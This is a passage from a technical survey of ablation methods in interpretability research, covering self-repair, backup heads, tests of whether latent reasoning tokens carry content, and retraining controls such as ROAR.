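| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
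| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Most common value | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Value from a random input | 17.9 to 27.0 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 39.3 |

The pattern resembles the earlier example in which a model outputs a component's value unchanged. If the component's average is close to zero there, replacing its value with zero does about as much damage as replacing it with the average, and using its value from another input does twice as much. Real models are not this simple, and the random inputs were unusual because they consisted of random characters or tokens, machine-generated text, or random pixels.

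The results also concern large groups of randomly chosen neurons. Replacing these groups with zeros or with means does similar total damage, but this doesn't show that both methods would rank individual neurons in the same order. The rankings could still differ for the minority of neurons whose mean is far from zero.

Replacements that do similar amounts of damage can also cause different kinds of damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* damaged attention and MLP weights to compare the language problems that result. As described earlier, replacing weights with their overall average changed next-word predictions by almost the same amount as replacing them with zeros, with a typical difference of about 2%. With a separate average for each row or column of the weight matrix, the typical difference rose to about 17% and 55%.

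For each replacement, they then calculated how the text written by models with damaged attention weights differed from the text written by models with damaged MLPs. The difference under zeros had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the difference under the overall average, so these two replacements gave a similar picture of what each part does. The similarity to zeros was only 0.38 with row averages and 0.40 with column averages, even though those averages were tiny compared with the weights they replaced. The check covered only one model, Gemma-3-1B, and one attention matrix, the one that produces keys.

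### Self-repair

A removal test can also make a component look less important than it is. In many language models, later components partly compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier one, an effect called self-repair. Early studies found it on single tasks or after removing whole layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for it after removing individual attention heads on general text, in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters.

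They compared each head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the amount that the head's output adds to the logit of the correct next word without passing through later components. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter ablates the head and lets the rest of the model respond. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

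Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Self-repair was incomplete on average, but in some cases it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct word's logit rose after the ablation. When Oskin removed groups of components, the predicted word's logit similarly fell by only 42% to 50% of the removed contributions.

Part of this compensation comes from normalisation alone. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the final hidden state by a factor $S$, which is proportional to the length of that state. If an ablation makes the state shorter, the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$, and everything that remains becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda express the change in the logit, for a head with no later components to respond to it, as

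$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02\cdot 15-1.02\cdot 0.5=-0.21$. A 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss.

The replacement affects the size of this distortion. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where it had the largest direct effect, $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of words with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, which had no later component to compensate for it, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had supported that word.

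Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation. Oskin instead measures the difference between the answer's logit and the highest logit among the other words. Rescaling all logits together can change the size of this difference but not which word has the higher logit.

Normalisation explains only part of self-repair, possibly 30% by Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate. Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract an earlier component. For example, a head may add 1 to a logit while a later neuron, in response to the head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That drop correctly measures how much the output depends on the head overall, but it understates the head's own contribution. A few such neurons often account for much of the repair in a layer, though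 they differ from prompt to prompt.

### Counterweights and doses

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair more generally. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each model that supplied about half the evidence for the answer. They then gradually varied the signal from these neurons and measured how later components responded.

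Their scale uses pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Let $a$ be a neuron's value on the current statement, $a'$ its value on the partner statement and $m$ the midpoint between them. A replacement value $v$ then corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

The dose is 1 for the neuron's normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value.

A zero can be extreme on this scale. In the earlier example, the neuron is 9 for a true statement and 11 for its false partner, so replacing its value with zero is a dose of 10 for the true statement and −10 for the false one. In both cases, the zero acts like a signal for "true" ten times as strong as usual. Replacing the value with the average, 10, is a dose of 0 and signals neither answer.

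Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which counteracted the earlier neurons' signal, and 16 passed it on. The counterweights were already working against the answer in the intact model, so they appear to help after an ablation only because this opposition disappears. A component that switched on only after damage would instead stay at its usual level until the signal became weak enough.

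The researchers selected the units because they affect words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other units. The relationship also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, so it does not predict the effect of a zero at a dose of 10. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far less than the 30% reported in 2024, but the studies used different models, tasks and components.

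### Backups that look unused

A small drop after a removal can also mean that another component took over. Suppose either of two components can supply the answer by itself. Removing just one makes no difference, but removing both destroys the answer. An experimenter who removes only one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, three attention heads called name movers help write the correct name. The correct name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and ablating all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate for the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

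To find such backups, the researchers first ablate a chosen set of components $S$, then ablate each remaining component $u$ as well. They score the component by

$$\text{growth}(u)=D(u\mid S)-D(u),$$

where $D(u)$ is the damage from ablating $u$ in the intact model and $D(u\mid S)$ is the additional damage from ablating it when $S$ is already missing. An irrelevant component has little effect in either case, while a backup has a large effect only in the second. The score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best score calculated from the intact model alone managed 66.5%, where 50% is chance.

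To test whether the backup heads would become active whichever heads they removed, Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. The same method then ranked the backups correctly only 40% of the time, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the identified heads at their normal outputs, the correct name's lead fell sharply. The change in these heads' outputs was therefore responsible for much of the repair.

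The two 2026 studies disagree about what such heads do before any damage. Gong and colleagues treat backups as largely dormant in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads on the same task and found that seven followed their proportional rule, all as counterweights. The studies used different interventions and measures, so some heads may fit each description.

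## Do the latent tokens of reasoning models carry content?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A latent reasoning model replaces some or all of these steps with latent tokens, which are vectors that the model feeds back to itself without turning them into words. Scoring higher than a model that answers straight away does not by itself show that the latent tokens contain intermediate reasoning. Researchers have tested whether they do by overwriting them, often with zeros. A drop in the score could again mean either that the tokens held information the model needed or that the replacement vectors were too unlike the inputs it was trained on.

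### How a model feeds vectors back to itself

To write text, a model turns the final hidden state at each position into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks a word, and uses that word's embedding as the next input. A latent reasoning model skips the choice of a word and uses the hidden state itself. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describe a step that amounts to

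$$e_t=z_k=h^{(L)}_{t-1},$$

where $h^{(L)}_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the last layer at position $t-1$, $e_t$ is the input vector at the next position, and $z_k$ is the $k$-th latent token. A hidden state has thousands of entries, so it could pass on far more than a single word.

Latent tokens take up positions in the sequence as words do, so overwriting them with zeros is like zeroing word embeddings.

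A benefit from latent tokens could come from three sources:

- Content. The vectors hold information about the current problem, such as an intermediate result.
- Extra computation. Each additional position gives the model another pass through all its layers before it has to answer. This could help even if every problem had the same vector there.
- Format. In training, a block of latent tokens always came before the answer, so the model may answer badly without one.

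Four comparisons can separate these sources. The table shows how each score should compare with that of the intact model.

| Source of the benefit | Latents from another input | Latents skipped | Separate model trained with blank placeholders | Separate model trained without latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Extra computation | Same | Lower | Same | Lower |
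| Format | Same | Lower | Same | Same |

The first column assumes that the replacement does no harm of its own, but latents from another input can also mislead a model.

### Four families of image models

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models that answer questions about images. LVR, Monet and ILVR have 7 billion parameters, and LanteRn has 3 billion. These models write some text, open a latent block with a special token, generate a fixed number of latent tokens (for example, 6 to 12), then close the block with another special token and return to text.

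Developers first train such a model on examples that include an intermediate image, usually a crop of the region that matters for the question. An image encoder or a teacher model converts the intermediate image into vectors called oracle latents. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat z_k,z_k^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ measures errors in predicting the text, $\hat z_k$ is the latent token that the model generates, $z_k^*$ is the oracle latent, $\ell$ measures the distance between them, and $\gamma$ sets how much that distance counts. A second stage typically uses reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and no longer requires the latents to resemble the oracle.

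Viveiros and colleagues replaced the latents that the finished models generated with one of the following:

- Latents computed from a crop of an unrelated image. These resemble vectors from training but have nothing to do with the question.
- Random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, which they did not match to the real latents.
- Zeros.
- Nothing. The closing token follows the opening token directly, so the model also loses the extra computing steps.
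- Oracle latents from the correct intermediate image.

The table gives percent accuracy on VisCoT, the dataset that supplied most of the training examples for all families except ILVR. "Supervised" refers to a model before reinforcement learning and "RL" to one after it.

| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn, supervised | LanteRn, RL | Monet, supervised | Monet, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
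| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Unrelated crop | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |
| Oracle | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |

Replacing the supervised Monet model's latents with zeros cut its accuracy from 76% to 41%, but the model scored 78% with no latents and 75% with latents from an unrelated crop. By the argument behind optimal ablation, lost information can account for at most about 1 of the 35 points, apart from sampling error, so a test with zeros alone would overstate how much the model depends on its latents. After reinforcement learning, Monet scored slightly higher with zeros than with its own latents.

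Replacing the latents with zeros also increased the share of attention that the following text gave to the latent block. This share rose from 1.92% to 7.08% in Monet after reinforcement learning, and from 0.46% to 2.23% in the supervised LanteRn model. Neither model lost accuracy on VisCoT under zeros, so extra attention to zeros is not enough to cause a collapse. Viveiros and colleagues did not report the attention shares for the supervised Monet model.

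The oracle latents, which are vectors from the correct intermediate image, test whether the models can use good latents but generate poor ones. They raised accuracy by at most 4 points. The largest gain was in LVR, which gained 5 points when it skipped the latents.

### When several replacements agree and still mislead

Skipping the latents can also sharply lower a model's score. On V\*, a test of finding small details in images, ILVR scored 63% with its own latents, 65% with zeros and only 46% when it skipped them. On GQA, a set of questions that require several reasoning steps about an image, the supervised Monet model scored 70.2% with its own latents and 69.8% with latents from unrelated crops, but 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% with none. The score with unrelated latents is evidence that the model did not need its own, and it outweighs the three low scores, as a similar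 result did for the registers in vision transformers.

Viveiros and colleagues tested whether each model did significantly better with its own latents than with every replacement. No model did on VisCoT, V\* or BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, across all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The evidence is strongest for VisCoT, which has 3,000 questions. V\* has 191 questions and the BLINK selection has 265, so a difference of a few points could go undetected on those two.

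A statistically significant drop in accuracy can come from the replacement itself rather than from losing the latents' content. On VisCoT, replacing ILVR's latents with zeros lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points (p < 0.001), but replacing them with latents from unrelated crops raised it by 1.3 points.

ILVR opened a latent block for only 1.1% of the GQA questions, so altering its latents could have little effect on its score, which was 83.9% under every condition. After reinforcement learning, Monet sometimes stopped without a final answer when the researchers altered its latents. They then added the opening words of a final-answer sentence and let the model complete it. This kept them from counting a missing answer as a wrong one and mistaking a formatting problem for lost information.

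On BabyVision, a set of synthetic visual puzzles, the supervised Monet model scored 36.3% with its own latents and at most 31.1% with any replacement. But always choosing the most frequent option would have scored 38.5%, so this is weak evidence of useful reasoning.

### Tasks in which latents matter

The interventions might be unable to detect content. To check this, Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on two tasks in which the oracle latents supplied information the model could not easily get elsewhere. They suspected models ignore latents made from crops because the input image already shows the same region.

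For the first task, they hid the relevant region in the input image but left it in the intermediate image. They also trained LanteRn on the ordinary images for comparison, after removing questions that another model could answer from the text alone.

| Latent tokens | Ordinary images | Relevant region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79% | 75% |
| Unrelated crop | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
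| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Separate model trained with pause tokens | 79% | 59% |

When the region was hidden, every replacement lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points, so the interventions can detect content that a model uses. Even the oracle latents did not fully make up for the hidden region, probably because averaging an image into a few vectors loses detail.

The second task used Tetris-like shapes. The model received a shape A, a rotated copy B and a third shape C, and had to choose which of four options showed C after the same rotation. The intermediate image showed the rotation. After training on 4,000 examples, the model answered 86% of 400 new questions correctly with oracle latents. It scored 30% with latents from an unrelated intermediate image, 26% with noise and 25%, the chance level, with zeros.

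With its own latents, the model scored only 33% on the Tetris-like task. It had learned to use informative latents but not to produce them. Its latents were almost the same for every question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The supervised LanteRn model showed the same similarity on VisCoT, where the oracle latents averaged only 0.60. Swapping these near-identical latents between questions would change very little. The latents from unrelated crops provide a stronger test because oracle latents vary more between images.

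### What a pause-token baseline adds

A pause token is a placeholder that is identical for every input, both in training and in use. It gives the model an extra position to compute in and becomes part of the format the model expects, but it contains no information about the problem. For each task, Viveiros and colleagues trained a second model with pause tokens in place of the oracle latents, keeping the data and the number of steps the same.

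On ordinary images, the pause-token model scored 79%, the same as LanteRn with oracle latents. The content of the latents therefore gave no measurable benefit on this task, even with perfect latents at test time. The extra computation or the format could still matter, since both models had the same number of positions. A third model trained without latent or pause tokens would have tested this.

With the region hidden, the pause-token model scored 59%, the same as LanteRn with zeros. Because the pause-token model never had the content, the match suggests that LanteRn's whole 16-point drop under zeros came from losing that content.

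The result on the Tetris-like task is harder to interpret. The pause-token model scored 34%, 9 points more than LanteRn with zeros, which suggests that the content accounts for about 52 of the 61 points LanteRn lost. The zeros themselves may have caused the other 9-point loss, or LanteRn may not have learned to use clues in the input image because the oracle latents made them unnecessary. Noise lowered its accuracy almost as much, which fits either explanation. Chance differences between training runs could also contribute, since the two models were trained separately.

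Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for Monet in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. They trained a model on Monet's data with a single placeholder token in place of each intermediate image. This model scored 82.7% on V\* and 72.5% on HR-Bench-4K, a test with high-resolution images. Monet's published scores were 83.3% and 71.0%, although Monet had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison slightly favours the placeholder model, since Li and colleagues chose its best version from several points in training.

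### Content and interface

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, distinguish the content of latent tokens from their interface, the slots set aside for them. They studied models that solve mathematics problems. Developers render written solutions as images, compress the images into a few vectors, and train the model to produce similar vectors from the question.

To test whether the latents carry content, the researchers gave the model latents from a different problem, or the same fixed sequence of latents for every problem. To test the interface, they replaced the latents with random vectors of the same length as the real ones, or deleted the latent slots.

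The researchers applied these interventions to three systems. Render-of-Thought (RoT) uses continuous vectors, DLR chooses its latents from a finite set of codes, and CALR is their own method. The table gives accuracy in percent on 300 grade-school problems. In the last column, the model kept the latents it had generated from the question but answered without access to the question.

| System | Own latents | Another problem's | One constant | Random vectors | Deleted | Question hidden |
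|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 43.0 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| DLR | 53.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| CALR | 64.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 61.9 |

RoT needed suitable vectors in its latent slots, but the same vectors could be used for every problem. Its latents resemble the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B in this respect. If only the two interface interventions had been run, RoT would have appeared to keep all its reasoning in the latents.

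Lost information cannot explain the fall to 1%, as another comparison confirms. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, RoT scored 37.8%, while a model with the same base, trained to answer directly without latents, scored 26.2%. Losing whatever the latents contributed should not have left RoT far below that model. Deleting them apparently disrupted a format that RoT was trained on. RoT's lead of about 12 points could come from extra computation or from other differences in training, and it is hard to tell which without a pause-token baseline.

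None of the four interventions had much effect on DLR, which relied on the question instead of its latents. However, text decoded from DLR's latents contained 53% of the arithmetic steps in the problem's reference solution, compared with only 13% of the steps in another problem's solution. For RoT, both figures were 1%. DLR's result shows that latents can contain recoverable reasoning steps that the model does not use to answer.

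Attention and gradients (measures of how strongly the answer responds to small changes in an input) were also poor indicators of whether the latents carried content. Of the attention RoT gave to the question and the latents, 39% went to the latents, and its answers were slightly more sensitive to small changes in the latents than in the question. Yet replacing all the latents with a constant did not change its accuracy.

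### Evidence that latents can carry reasoning

CALR failed under all four interventions, but these failures alone do not show how much content it lost. Latents from another problem lead it to answer the wrong problem, so its 1.4% accuracy in that test partly reflects false information. The result with the question hidden is better evidence, because CALR still solved 61.9% of the problems when its latents were the only source of information about them. The latents must therefore have contained most of what it needed. The researchers had trained it for this by often hiding the question from the part of the model that produces the answer.

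They also tested whether CALR used an intermediate result in later steps, by pairing problems that had the same final answer but different first results. For example, one problem might lead to 12, which the model halves to get 6, while a second reaches 6 by way of 20. If the model continues from the second problem's 20 but halves it as in the first problem, it should answer 10, which is wrong for both.

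The researchers replaced one of CALR's four blocks of latents with the matching block from the partner problem and let the model generate the remaining blocks. The model gave the predicted answer in 75.0% of 120 pairs and 80.0% of another 120. When they replaced the same block only after the model had generated the others, it gave the predicted answer in 0.8% of cases. As in the colour experiment with registers, an effect this specific suggests that the latents carry content.

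Even in CALR, replacing blocks with zeros overstated how much their content mattered. In a further experiment, replacing the earlier blocks that CALR uses to generate the later ones lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 38.7% with zeros and to 45.4% with blocks from another problem. At least 6.7 of the 25.1 points lost with zeros came from the use of zeros rather than from losing the content.

Wei and colleagues had a conflict of interest in comparing the three systems, because they were presenting CALR as an improvement on RoT and DLR. They also tested their own reproduction of DLR. These concerns apply less to the main contrast within RoT, because they used the released model and the differences were very large.

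### Matched noise and swapped latents

Li and colleagues replaced the latents of Mirage, a model trained to plan routes around obstacles, with matched noise and other substitutes. They tested the model after each of its two training stages.

| Latent tokens | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 64.2% | 77.0% |
| Own latents plus noise | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Matched noise | 64.5% | 76.2% |
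| One fixed vector | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| A constant close to zero | 65.0% | 35.5% |

After the second stage, values near zero caused the model to repeat itself and lowered its accuracy by 41.5 points. Matched noise removed the same information but lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. The near-zero values had done no harm after the first stage, so further training made the same model sensitive to them.

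Li and colleagues also set all of Monet's latents to one shared vector. Accuracy changed from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\*, from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench-4K, and from 46.9% to 46.2% on a third benchmark. These results agree with those of Viveiros and colleagues for Monet after reinforcement learning.

Like the CALR paper, this study promotes a competing method, a model that describes the intermediate image in words. When the researchers had another model rewrite these descriptions to lead to a wrong answer, accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. They take this as evidence that the words matter more than latents do, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the replacements for latents contained no such false message.

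In an earlier study of text-only models, *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four language models with Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent tokens. They then swapped the five latent tokens, or the written reasoning, between MMLU questions.

| Model | Accuracy with own and swapped latents | Answers changed | Accuracy with own and swapped written reasoning | Answers changed |
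|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% |

Swapping the latents changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, so the latents had some influence. Accuracy hardly changed because these changes roughly cancelled out. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy more, but it also gave the model false information about the question, so the larger drops do not directly measure how much useful content the written reasoning contained.

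The choice of tasks limits this result. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on logic puzzles and tested them on general knowledge. Many of the test questions may not require multi-step reasoning, and the models had not learned to use latents for such questions.

### The case for meaningful latents

Chang and colleagues conclude instead, from experiments with similar text models, that latents are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. They found that a simple linear map could turn latent tokens into vectors close to those that a model produces when it writes out the same step. Small changes to an early latent, designed to favour a particular answer, altered 21.5% to 24.1% of answers.

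Their swapping experiment gives less support to this view. Removing all the latents changed 10.7% of answers, but inserting another problem's latents changed only 2.5%. Inserting another problem's written reasoning changed 95%. If they chose the other problems independently, lost content can explain changes in at most 2.5% of answers, so much of the effect of removal must have another cause, such as the loss of the expected format.

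Chang and colleagues also report that 48.3% of the swaps moved the model towards the other problem's answer. But if a shift can only go towards that answer or away from it, about half would go towards it by chance.

The targeted changes show that latents can affect an answer, but not that they normally determine it. The experimenters searched for a direction that the answer was sensitive to, and the model's own latents may vary little in that direction. The linear map shows that the latents contain information, but the model may not use it. DLR's latents contained recoverable arithmetic steps that made almost no difference to its answers.

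### How far the findings extend

In the intervention studies, the latents of several published models added little problem-specific information to the final answer. These findings are not all independent, because Viveiros and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested Monet. The models tested were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

For image models, the main explanation depends on the training data. Viveiros and colleagues showed that LanteRn uses latents when they provide information missing from the input image, but did not retrain the other three families in the same way. The pause-token results for LanteRn also do not show whether extra computation helps ILVR or LVR.

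The role of latents also depends on the task in text models. Viveiros and colleagues cite work by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who could shorten or remove latents in logical reasoning without hurting performance but found that they played a larger role in mathematics. CALR shows that a model can learn to store intermediate results in its latents and use them, at least for grade-school arithmetic. Li and colleagues accordingly criticize only current methods, not latent reasoning in general.

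## Can extra training tell an unreadable form from absent content?

A model can fail because the information it needs is missing, or because the information is present in a form the model has not learned to use. Extra training can help distinguish these cases, because a model can often learn to use an unfamiliar form but cannot learn to recover missing information. Researchers use training as a control in three ways, each to answer a different question.

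| What the experimenter trains | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, on inputs without the content | Can a model learn the task from what remains? | The new model may use information that the original ignored |
| The model itself, on intact and blanked inputs | How much does performance depend on the content once blanks are familiar? | The training can change what the model relies on |
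| A small translator attached to a frozen model | Is the content present in a form that a simple function can convert? | The translator may work out the answer itself |

The pause-token models described earlier are an example of new models trained without the content.

### Remove And Retrain

The best-known version of retraining is Remove And Retrain (ROAR), a four-step test of methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's decision. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

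1. Use the scoring method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new network from a random starting point on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the average accuracy with the result of replacing randomly chosen pixels.

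A good scoring method should lower the new network's accuracy more than random choice does. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement colour is uninformative only to a network that has learned to treat it that way.

In their experiments, replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut a ResNet-50 network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information for at least 63.53% accuracy, so missing information can explain at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

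Unfamiliar input didn't necessarily cause the other 63 points. The original network may have relied on details that the replacement destroyed, while the new networks learned to use other clues. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the importance scores.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that a model has to recover a signal $z$ from three inputs,

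$$x_1=z+n,\qquad x_2=z+2n,\qquad x_3=n,$$

where $n$ is random noise with an average of 0. The original model computes $x_1-x_3$, which equals $z$. If an experimenter replaces $x_3$ with 0, the model outputs $z+n$ and makes errors. A new model trained without $x_3$ can compute $2x_1-x_2$, which also equals $z$, so retraining shows no loss at all. Yet zero is an ordinary value for $x_3$, and the original model failed because it lost information that it was using.

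Something similar may have happened in an experiment on artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining. Only 4 of the 16 inputs contained the signal, but all 16 contained some of the same noise. When the researchers first removed the 12 inputs without the signal, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as misleading. But a model can use an input that contains only noise to cancel the noise in the others, so the original model may have depended on some of the 12.

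### Information that survives the removal

A retrained model can also stay accurate because the removal left other useful information in the input. If a favourable film review contains both "great" and "liked", either word is enough to identify the opinion. If a model uses only "great", an accurate importance method will mark only that word. After that word is removed, a new model can learn from "liked", so the method will seem to have failed.

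Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, addressed this problem by recalculating the importance scores after each round of removal and retraining. Once "great" is gone, the retrained model has to use "liked", which the method can then mark for removal. On medical records with many repetitions, only this recursive version showed that a common gradient-based method performed better than random choice. Removing one word per round would be most thorough, but every round requires training a new model, so the researchers usually removed 10% of the words at a time.

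The pattern of blanks can itself reveal the answer, like the giraffe-shaped gap described earlier. Retraining makes this worse because the new model can learn from thousands of labelled examples what each gap shape means. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) cite evidence in *F-Fidelity* that this leakage can be large enough to affect ROAR's results.

ROAR also has a problem with importance methods that give negative scores to pixels that count against the chosen category. It removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it leaves those with strongly negative scores in place. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) that these pixels can be highly informative. For example, a patch of fur might raise the logit for "cat" by 1 and the logit for "dog" by 2. In a choice between these two categories, the patch lowers the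 probability of "cat" and so gets a negative score, although it would help a new model distinguish cats from cars.

Cai and colleagues compared several ways of removing 90% of an image's features, ranked by a method called integrated gradients. When they removed features in order of the absolute value of their scores, accuracy after retraining was 6% lower than with random removal. When they kept the features with the highest scores, accuracy was more than 20% higher than under ROAR. The order of removal may therefore partly explain why Hooker and colleagues found integrated gradients no better than random choice. Keeping the highest-ranked features is also an easier test, since a method has to find enough useful evidence but not all of it.

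### The data-processing criticism

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) question whether a good ROAR score shows that an importance map reflects the model it is supposed to explain. They start from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

Let $A$ be the importance map for an image $X$, and let $Z$ stand for the model and the method that produced the map. Blurring the map gives a new map $\tilde A$. Because the blur uses nothing except the map,

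$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The blurred map can't tell us more about the model than the original map did. If blurring nevertheless improves the ROAR score, the improvement does not show that the map has become more informative about the model.

Song and colleagues use a two-pixel example to prove that the score can improve even when a map loses all information about the model. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the correct label is the colour of the first pixel. One model's map marks the first pixel as important, and another model's map marks the second. Converting both into the same fixed map, which always marks the first pixel, removes all information about either model. The fixed map still gets the best possible score, because removing the first pixel removes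 all information about the label.

The same thing happened with real images. Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to importance maps on three image datasets and compared average accuracy after retraining, where lower accuracy counts as a better score. A Gaussian blur lowered accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads the highest values to neighbouring pixels lowered it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a later variant of ROAR. These counts don't reflect the size of the differences, some of which were small.

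The shape of the removed area probably explains much of this. On a dataset of bird photographs, the researchers removed half of each image without using a model to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 70.99% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.15% when they removed one random rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that contain nearly the same information, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird. Blurring an importance map has a similar effect because it makes the removed pixels cluster.

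This criticism applies to using ROAR to rank importance methods. High accuracy after retraining still proves that the remaining input contains enough information for the task, provided the gaps do not reveal the answer. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is gone, since the new model may have failed to learn to use it.

### Training the model to expect blanks

An experimenter can train one model to handle many kinds of blanks instead of training a new model for every set of removals. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, did this for models that classify text. They doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every text with the same label. In each copy, they kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and blanked out the rest.

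Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but the models became much less sensitive to missing tokens, by up to 22.9 points of accuracy when tokens were removed at random.

The training also reduced the differences between ways of blanking out tokens. Hase and colleagues compared five, including zero vectors, a special mask token and an attention mask that hides the removed tokens. In a BERT model trained normally to judge film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token. On another dataset, they trained separate models to expect four of the five types. The differences almost disappeared, although zero vectors still did 2.23 points worse than the attention mask when 80% of the tokens were missing. Much of the extra damage from zeros in ordinary models therefore seems to occur because the models are unfamiliar with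 them, which training can fix.

Training models with blanks also makes the removed words appear less important. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the researchers searched for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence in its answer. Removing them reduced confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models trained with blanks. The difference of about 24 points suggests that unfamiliar blanks had inflated the reduction in ordinary models. It isn't an exact estimate of that effect, because the search chose words separately for each group and the two groups may rely on different words.

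Hase and colleagues disagree with part of the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that when a particular trained model loses confidence after an experimenter replaces some words, the replacement clearly caused the drop. A model familiar with the blanks would be a different model. They still object to unfamiliar blanks, because readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. If a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words and never receives a mask token in training, its response to that token instead depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights.

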